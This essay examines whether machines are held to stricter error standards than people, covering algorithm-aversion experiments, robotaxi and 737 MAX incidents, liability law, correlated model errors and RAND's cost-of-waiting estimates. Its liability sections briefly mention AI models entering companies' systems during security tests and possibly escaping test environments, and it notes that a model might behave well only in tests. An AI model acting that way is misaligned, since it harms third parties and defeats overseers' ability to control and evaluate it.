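*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react when they see a machine fail. Participants played admissions officers and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes, and the participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Before choosing whose predictions would determine their pay, each participant saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both, or neither.

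People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform them. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. This also happened in a task about airline passengers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the model's competitor was a stranger instead of the participant.

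People lost confidence in the model after seeing it perform, while their confidence in the human forecaster mostly held steady. One likely reason is that everyone already knows people make mistakes. Someone who expects a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect will think less of it after seeing it miss by an average of 23 percentile places, as it did in the first study. That would explain the loss of confidence, but it doesn't justify choosing a human forecaster who missed by an average of 27.

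*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants in these experiments who hadn't seen any results chose the model more often than the human. The aversion came from seeing the model fail, though later writers have often cited the experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms in their own experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then guessed again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Some participants read that it came from other people, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% of the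 way when it was attributed to people.

The results were similar when people predicted which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict one of these results, and those researchers expected the opposite. But the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

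The two sets of experiments are compatible because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Many people start out expecting machines to be good at numbers, so an error disappoints them more, even if it is understandable. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, a 2025 experiment, found that participants marked the AI down even for missing people who were hard to see, although they minded less when the AI missed someone only briefly.

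People seem more willing to accept a machine's errors when they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People may therefore react differently to the same error rate in a diagnostic program, which a doctor can overrule, and in a robotaxi, where the passenger can't take the wheel.

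### What people choose in practice

Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that many of us would hesitate to trust a satnav again after it sent us on a slower route. Yet more than a billion people use Google Maps, as Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note, and it has surely sent many of them into traffic jams. Dietvorst and Bartels contrast this with medicine, where people prefer not to rely on algorithms and even prefer doctors who don't consult one.

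Chatbots are a stronger case, because their mistakes are common and well known. Billions of people use AI every day through tools such as ChatGPT, according to *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025). People use chatbots even though they can get a tenth or more of simple questions about voting wrong. Robotaxis have also grown quickly. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than a third of all the driverless miles the company has recorded.

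This growth shows that many people will use machines that sometimes fail, but it is weaker evidence of how many errors they accept. A chatbot user may never notice a mistake, and a bad route usually adds a few minutes to a trip. People also weigh price and convenience along with accuracy, so someone who would like fewer errors may still use the product.

Growth in robotaxi rides is also compatible with the surveys. If only 11% of Americans were willing to ride in a slightly safer car, that would still be tens of millions of people, enough to keep a large fleet busy while most of the country refused. Passengers also chose the risk, so their rides aren't evidence of what pedestrians and other drivers, who can't opt out, would accept. Utah's prescription service, where a mistake could injure the user, has attracted few requests so far, though that may just be because few residents have heard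 of it.

### How large the gap is, and whether it fades

On average, people have a small preference for humans over AI across many kinds of product and task. Zehnle and colleagues combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 on a standard scale where zero means no difference. If one random person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same thing, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time. This average covers all sorts of reactions to AI, so it doesn't measure tolerance of errors specifically. The researchers also found that resistance to AI depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it.

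Another review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), suggests when to expect the gap. Based on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, it proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and don't feel that the task needs personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI for forecasting sales or working out the period of a painting. This fits the evidence from medicine fairly well. Patients may see a scan as a measurement but a treatment plan as personal, and so be stricter with a machine about the plan.

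An average can hide disagreement. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, while many others didn't shift at all. A company could win over the first group with a good safety record, but a regulator has to deal with both groups.

When researchers asked directly about errors or accidents, the gap was usually larger than these averages suggest, but far smaller than the thousandfold improvement that Mobileye's engineers thought the public would demand. The Danish staff allowed AI about 60% as many errors as people. The Chinese and South Korean respondents allowed self-driving cars about a fifth as many deaths as human drivers. The gap is clearest when a machine could injure someone and the people judging it can't intervene and are thinking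 explicitly about machines and humans. It shrinks or reverses when the machine gives useful advice that people can ignore, or when a person shares the blame.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept more errors from machines. The Danish staff had a good deal of training in AI and still set a lower error limit for it than for humans, and the macular patients who said they knew most about AI were less keen on an AI checker than the other patients. Dietvorst's experiments show that seeing a machine make mistakes can make people stricter.

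Long, uneventful use may have the opposite effect. In the trial behind the Swedish interviews, radiologists called back more women than usual in the first few months and then returned to their usual rate, which Viberg Johansson and colleagues interpret as growing trust. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax soon after a self-driving car sets off, and sometimes come to trust it too much. But showing that tolerance grows would require asking the same people about acceptable error rates before and after years of using a machine, and none of these studies did that.

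One well-publicised failure can also undo some of the progress. In late 2017, 63% of Americans told the American Automobile Association that they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the share had risen to 73%.

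## How do regulators and courts respond to machine errors?

Regulators have let some machines keep running after people died and have stopped others before they hurt anyone. If institutions tolerated fewer errors from machines than from people, one serious mistake should be enough to stop any of them.

| Case | Harm | Response | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | One pedestrian killed | Arizona suspended Uber's tests after eight days | Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December and sold the business in 2020 |
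| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 people killed in two crashes | Regulators grounded the fleet within days of the second crash | US regulators let it fly again after 20 months |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | One pedestrian seriously injured | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after 22 days | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Waymo robotaxis on freeways, 2026 | No reported injuries or collisions | California banned them from freeways | Service on city streets continued |

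### What regulators reacted to

Uber's self-driving software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software never predicted she would cross, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when its own software was driving, and the safety driver was streaming a television show.

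Any of Uber's test cars could have made the same mistake, but Arizona's governor suspended the tests before investigators had published these findings. He was responding to the death and to a video of the crash, which he called disturbing. The suspension applied only to Uber, and less than nine months later Waymo launched a paid taxi service in the same suburbs, at first with safety drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged its safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

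Regulators were more patient with the 737 MAX. Its software could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. After the first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA told airlines how pilots should counter the problem and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Regulators grounded the planes only after a second one crashed in March 2019 and its flight looked similar to the first.

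By then the crash rate alone was a strong reason to ground the planes. The MAX had had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights, at least six times the 2018 rate for large passenger aircraft as a whole, which was roughly one in 3 million. Evidence of concealment mattered later, when Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The FAA had already lifted the grounding before that settlement.

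Concealment mattered much sooner in the Cruise case. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Cruise's cars keep driving for three weeks after the crash, then suspended the permits when it learned about the dragging. It accused Cruise of withholding that part of the video, which the company denied. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

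The DMV gave both the danger and the misrepresentation as reasons. It learned of both at about the same time, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if Cruise had disclosed the dragging. The defect was also repeatable, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

The best evidence that regulators have little tolerance for machine errors is California's treatment of Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and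 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

The DMV seems to have made this decision because Waymo's cars repeated their errors. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they drove past ramp closures and into construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the cars made the same errors again. Waymo often cites its 82% reduction in injury crashes, but that comparison excludes freeways, so it gave the DMV little reason to overlook the incidents.

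The ban was also narrow. It didn't affect city streets. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in other states too, but it kept operating in 15 metropolitan areas.

### Why one error can stop a whole fleet

In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which incorrectly predicted where the pickup was heading. Two human drivers might also have misjudged it, but the first driver's mistake would have been much weaker evidence of what the second would do.

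Waymo recalled every car with that software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles and gives the share with the defect as 100%, which doesn't mean that every car would crash. In a recall for a badly made part, perhaps only a few cars have a faulty one, but a software flaw is in every copy and appears whenever the right conditions occur.

A large fleet also often encounters rare conditions. Waymo's cars were driving about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a confusing road layout occurs once in a million miles, the fleet encounters it about 17 times a month. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years, so nobody could tell whether that person would make the same mistake twice.

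In the United States, a recall requires the manufacturer to fix a safety defect in every affected vehicle free of charge. A court that convicts a careless driver can take away only that person's licence. In the Cruise case, the human driver who first hit the pedestrian fled the scene. Even if the police had caught that driver, other drivers would have kept their licences.

A recall can follow a single event. In April 2026, an empty Waymo failed to stop for an impassable flooded road. Waymo made its first changes to its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The recall covered 3,791 cars, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

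But a recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo can often update the software remotely, sometimes before it files the paperwork. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles, and Fox 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reported that every affected car had already received the update. Each of the two recalls in November 2026 appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, ten times as many as in the 2024 recall, so the company kept growing despite the recalls.

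The school-bus case shows how regulators judge such defects. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but in late 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025, so a new version may have introduced it. No collisions occurred, and Waymo said it had fully deployed its fix by 17 November.

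A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That doesn't prove the fix did nothing, because the flawed software ran for about three months and its replacements for almost a year. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had halved their rate, but a fix that worked well should have left very few.

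Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses roughly 40 million times a year in the United States, according to estimates by state school-transport officials. Waymo's cars might do so less often per mile, but NHTSA is investigating whether the company repaired a known defect. A regulator can therefore fault a machine even if it makes errors no more often than people do.

### One crash, judged twice

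Courts draw a similar distinction. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dusk, when the sun is low. If a person was driving, the cyclist would normally have to prove *negligence*, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care. A driver who kept to the speed limit and watched the road, but was briefly dazzled by the sun, may not have been negligent, and the cyclist would then get no compensation from the driver.

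Suppose a robotaxi has the same crash because the sun dazzled its cameras. The cyclist can bring a *product liability* claim against the manufacturer, and the court would ask whether the car was defective. If a $200 filter would have let the cameras detect the cyclist, the car's design may be defective even though its engineers worked carefully and a careful human driver would also have hit her.

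In a negligence case, the court compares the driver with a reasonable person. In a product case, it may compare the car with a safer car the company could have built, so a robotaxi that crashes far less often than human drivers can still be defective. This product test is close to the reasonably practicable standard.

Product liability isn't automatic, however. In many American states, anyone who claims a design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative existed. The cyclist might lose against the robotaxi company too if no practical sensor could have detected her. Because a court will ask what a reasonable company would have built, the two kinds of claim can rely on much the same evidence.

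In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction and killed a woman while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla's design and warnings defective, and assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to the company. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

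The driver got most of the blame, as people did in the experiments on cars that a human and a machine control together. But the punitive damages were much larger than Tesla's share of the compensation. Juries impose such damages to punish conduct, so the amount probably reflects their view of the company as well as of one error by its software.

### New liability rules

In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive updates rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries whether or not it was at fault, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

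Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which can differ from what they actually expect. Some of the Swedish women thought medical technology should make no mistakes, but a court could decide that nobody is entitled to expect that.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove, which matters when nobody can point to a faulty line in an AI model. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume this if a defect seems likely but the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. The company can then try to show that the product was not defective.

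Only individuals can claim under the new directive, and only for products that are on the market, so it would not have helped the companies whose systems Claude models entered during security tests. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who have to prove fault, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including some during testing.

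American proposals come closer to covering those incidents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text matches that description, a company whose model broke into a stranger's computer couldn't escape liability just by showing it had tested the model carefully. A human employee who did the same thing by accident might owe nothing unless the victim proved carelessness.

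The draft is far from law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

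Victims may be able to get compensation under existing law. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that courts could treat some AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Under a principle that goes back to an English case of 1868, people who keep something dangerous must pay for the damage if it escapes, however careful they were. One obstacle, Desai says, is that activities in common use don't qualify. That exception would probably cover an ordinary chatbot, but perhaps not an unreleased model that gets out of its test environment.

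### Errors that brought little punishment

Companies have often paid little for errors in software that gives advice or keeps records. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary standard of negligence and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge didn't punish the company that made the chatbot, only the people who should have checked its output.

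The Horizon scandal in Britain is a much more serious example. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software used in Post Office branches, made money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which was very hard for a shopkeeper to produce. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by law in 2024. In this case, institutions trusted the machine too much and blamed people for its errors.

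The response to robotaxis may differ partly because their errors are easier to see. Anyone can see a car driving into a construction zone, but a false accounting entry looks like a correct one. The United States also has an agency that can order car recalls but no equivalent for chatbots.

Courts may become less lenient as the harm gets worse. Desai lists several lawsuits over chatbots. In one, filed against OpenAI in October 2026, a couple alleges that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication, which led to her death. A ruling that a chatbot is a defective product would expose its maker to claims from other users who received similar advice.

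Physical machines have also stayed in service after serious incidents. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers, after an investigation that included fatal crashes. Owners kept using Autopilot. Waymo continued to expand after the first fatal crashes involving its cars. A policy of stopping the fleet after any death would have stopped it several times, though involvement in a crash doesn't prove that Waymo was at fault.

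### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in consequential decisions, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason, because developers struggle to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will operate. One hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

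The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now operates in 15 metropolitan areas. It drives about 17 million miles a month, but Americans drive about 275 billion, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. Utah's prescription service has also started slowly.

Robotaxis would have spread slowly even if nobody had worried about crashes, because they need expensive cars, depots and preparation in each new city. Their slow adoption therefore isn't good evidence that society tolerates few errors. Adoption is speeding up, but even if Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to reach half of American driving.

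## Is a stricter standard for machines justified?

Holding machines to a stricter standard than people can do harm. If self-driving cars must be five times safer than human drivers, a car that is only three times safer stays off the road, and people die in crashes it would have avoided. Anyone who defends such a rule has to show that a machine does more harm than a person with the same error rate, or that something matters besides the amount of harm.

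### Errors that coincide

Suppose two radiologists read the same scans and each misses 5% of tumours. If their errors are independent, both miss the same tumour only 0.25% of the time (5% × 5%). Two copies of one AI model that share all their errors still miss 5%, because the second copy catches nothing the first missed. A hospital that replaced both radiologists with this model would miss 20 times as many tumours, even though each reader was as accurate as before.

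Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two readers err together. If both have the error rate p, it comes to

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3, both readers miss about 1.7% of tumours, nearly seven times the figure for independent readers.

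The hospital could buy its second model from another company, but recent measurements suggest that this helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine voters with that correlation are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

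independent voters. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Larger groups have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of those problems, but no vote among the models could have solved the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

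Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time; random picks would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases. All seven failed the same 11 cases, and six recommended the same operation for a patient who needed none.

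Gorbett and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of pairing models from different families. When the models' verdicts were read one way, this cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read another way, that share rose slightly.

But human errors are correlated too. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch breast scans, each read by two radiologists who hadn't seen each other's verdicts. Of the 866 cancers that came to light within about two years, the first reader had found 616, or 71%. An equally good second reader with independent errors would have found about 178 of the other 250, but the actual second readers found 82. Some of the remaining cancers had probably grown since the scan, so these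 figures overstate how much the readers' errors overlapped, but the combined error rate of two radiologists is clearly well above the 0.25% in the example.

It is harder to say whether people's errors overlap less than machines' do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the right answer in that study was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

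Pairing a person with a machine may work better than pairing two people or two machines, though the person's and machine's errors also overlap. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared an AI with radiologists on 454 cancers. Both missed the same 145, compared with about 85 expected if their errors were independent. The AI still found 66 that the radiologists had missed.

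Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes them worse when the harm grows faster than the number of errors, or when the same person suffers all of them. Suppose that each of 10,000 robotaxis breaks down on one day in 10,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car a day stops in the road. If they coincide, all 10,000 cars stop at once, on average every 27 years. A city can tow one car a day, but 10,000 stranded cars could block every ambulance.

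In hiring, for example, the same person can suffer repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some were presumably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, but a good candidate whom the models misjudge has few other places to try.

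Another reply is that a company can repair a shared flaw in every copy at once, while thousands of radiologists with the same blind spot would each need retraining. This is an advantage, but somebody has to notice the flaw first, and when every copy makes the same mistake, no disagreement between them reveals it. The repair may also fail, as Waymo's school-bus fix seems to have done. Until the company finishes a repair, an attacker who has found an input that fools one copy can use it on all of them.

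The best remedy is to limit how often the whole system fails, including its backups. If the error rate of two identical models were halved from 5% to 2.5%, together they would still miss ten times as many tumours as two independent readers with error rates of 5%. Regulators would need to know how often the readers err on the same case, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI don't appear to require this.

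### One system, millions of decisions

A doctor who handles 5,000 prescription renewals a year and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 harms about five patients a year. A program with the same error rate that handles 10 million renewals harms 10,000. The 2,000 doctors needed to do the same work would harm just as many, although the program looks far more dangerous than any one of them. If the machine only replaces human decisions, its scale makes errors more visible but doesn't increase their number.

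A cheap machine may also make decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. If an easier service raised the number of renewals to 15 million, the program would harm 15,000 patients. But some of the patients who got the five million extra renewals would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Whether the benefit outweighs the added harm depends on how many of them needed it.

Scale does support strictness in another way, because it makes precautions cheaper per decision. Suppose that an improvement costing $1 million a year prevents a tenth of all harmful mistakes. For a single doctor, it would prevent one mistake every two years, at a cost of $2 million each, while for the program it would prevent 1,000 mistakes a year at $1,000 each. The reasonably practicable standard would therefore require the company to pay for the improvement.

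### Mistakes that people don't expect

Institutions have learned to catch common human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the examples of casinos rotating their dealers and hospitals counting surgical instruments after an operation. Such safeguards work because human errors follow patterns. People err at the edge of their knowledge or when tired, one error in a subject suggests others, and people out of their depth often say so. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on easy and hard questions alike, and with full confidence.

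If they are right, the same error rate could do more harm. Suppose that doctors and a program each make 10 mistakes per 1,000 prescriptions, and that pharmacists catch eight of the doctors' mistakes but only five of the program's. Two of the doctors' mistakes reach patients, compared with five of the program's. To be as safe as the doctors, the program could make no more than four mistakes per 1,000.

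Newer evidence supports the claim that machines make different errors from people, but not that those errors are random. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people with 18 models on 19 kinds of problem, and found that the kinds hardest for people tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

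Breast screening shows a similar difference. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which an AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Such patterns are useful because a hospital that knows what its software tends to miss can tell radiologists to look for it. In Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (2026), two companies' programs for reading lung scans mostly missed the same type of faint nodule, so buying both would be a poor safeguard, but having radiologists check for that type might work.

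Some AI errors resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders concede that rewording a question can change a model's answer but point out that rewording a survey question can change people's answers too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models make similar errors in everyday reasoning. Users can also guard against a machine's errors in ways that a person would not put up with, such as asking it the same question many times in different words.

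People need time to learn when to trust a new safeguard, however, and until they do, they can lose much of its benefit. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI read each scan first and a radiologist read it second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged.

### Blame and consent

A surgeon whose carelessness kills a patient can apologise, explain what happened and lose the right to practise. Fear of this also keeps other surgeons careful. A machine has no career to lose and, as far as anyone knows, feels no remorse. The company behind it may treat compensation as a cost of doing business.

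But a court can hold the maker liable, and a company usually has more money than a careless driver and more power to prevent the next accident. People also escape punishment for many honest mistakes. Above all, reducing a machine's error rate wouldn't make it capable of remorse. The argument therefore supports clear liability, prompt disclosure and a named person who must answer for failures, but not a demand for five times fewer errors. If the law leaves nobody liable, regulators have a reason to require more proof of safety in advance, because the maker has less to lose from being careless.

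The objection about consent is that a robotaxi company profits from rides while pedestrians bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. A patient who tries an AI service can at least weigh the danger against the convenience. It seems unfair to make one group less safe so that another can save money.

Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians for their own benefit, and a pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi gains if a safer one replaces a human-driven car. The objection is still sound if the machine makes bystanders less safe than they were, which an average that includes passengers can hide. It therefore supports a separate requirement that the risk to pedestrians and cyclists must not rise. A machine could meet this requirement by being as safe for them as human drivers are. A stricter standard would need another reason, such as the company's ability to pay for cheap precautions.

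### A margin for what tests miss

A machine that only matches human performance in tests may actually be worse than people. Suppose human drivers would have had 10 serious crashes over the distance a self-driving fleet has driven. The fleet must have had no more than four for the 95% upper bound on its crash rate to fall below the human rate.

| Crashes expected from human drivers | Most crashes the fleet can have | Reduction required |
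|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 83 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 947 | 5% |

The required margin shrinks as the evidence grows. Requiring this margin isn't a double standard, since a new doctor also has to pass exams and work under supervision before practising alone. The table assumes the human rate is known exactly, so a real margin would have to be larger. A major software update may mean starting again near the top of the table.

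More driving doesn't reduce uncertainty about what a hacker could do or whether a model behaves well only in tests. Requiring a lower crash rate wouldn't help much with either problem. Both need separate precautions, such as limits on what the machine can do and a way to shut it off.

### The price of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm from a stricter standard comes from RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users enter their own assumptions about how fast self-driving cars spread and improve, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

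| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Almost perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, when most people still don't own one. Waiting until 2040 therefore avoids few deaths caused by immature cars but delays the benefits of mature ones by many years. Over the long term, early release saves more lives in all 500 scenarios.

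These are calculations from assumptions, not forecasts. The most important assumption is that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If a company could make its cars nearly perfect with a small fleet, a strict standard would delay them much less. Waymo's record partly supports this possibility, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers though they do only a tiny share of American driving. But Waymo built that record on public roads, and a rule requiring near-perfection from the start would have kept its cars off them.

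The model's listed inputs also don't include which drivers switch to self-driving cars. If mostly careful drivers bought the early cars, deaths could rise at first. Kalra's husband co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, but RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

A report by Kalra and Groves, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concludes that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. They don't recommend accepting every car that is only barely better than the average human driver. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths. The numbers are a strong argument against requiring near-perfection, but a much weaker one against requiring cars to be modestly safer than human drivers.

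### When a less accurate machine saves more lives

Some philosophers go further and argue for a lower standard. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that speed and cost can sometimes justify a hospital's use of an AI that is less accurate than its doctors.

To show why speed matters, they use sepsis, in which each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. In their hypothetical group of 100 patients, doctors diagnose 90 correctly, miss five who have sepsis and wrongly diagnose five who don't. An AI gets only 80 right, with 10 errors of each kind, but makes its diagnoses hours earlier. The five patients the doctors miss die, as do 10 whom they diagnose correctly but too late, for a total of 15 deaths. With the AI, only the 10 it misses die.

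The argument requires that delay is very dangerous and that unnecessary treatment does little harm. Mainz and colleagues think both are true of sepsis, because antibiotics and fluids are safe for most patients, although overuse of antibiotics breeds resistance. The numbers in the example are invented, and a real program might be fast but miss far more cases, like the hospital program that missed two thirds of them. The AI in the example is less accurate but leads to fewer deaths, so the example shows that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, not that people should accept more deaths from machines.

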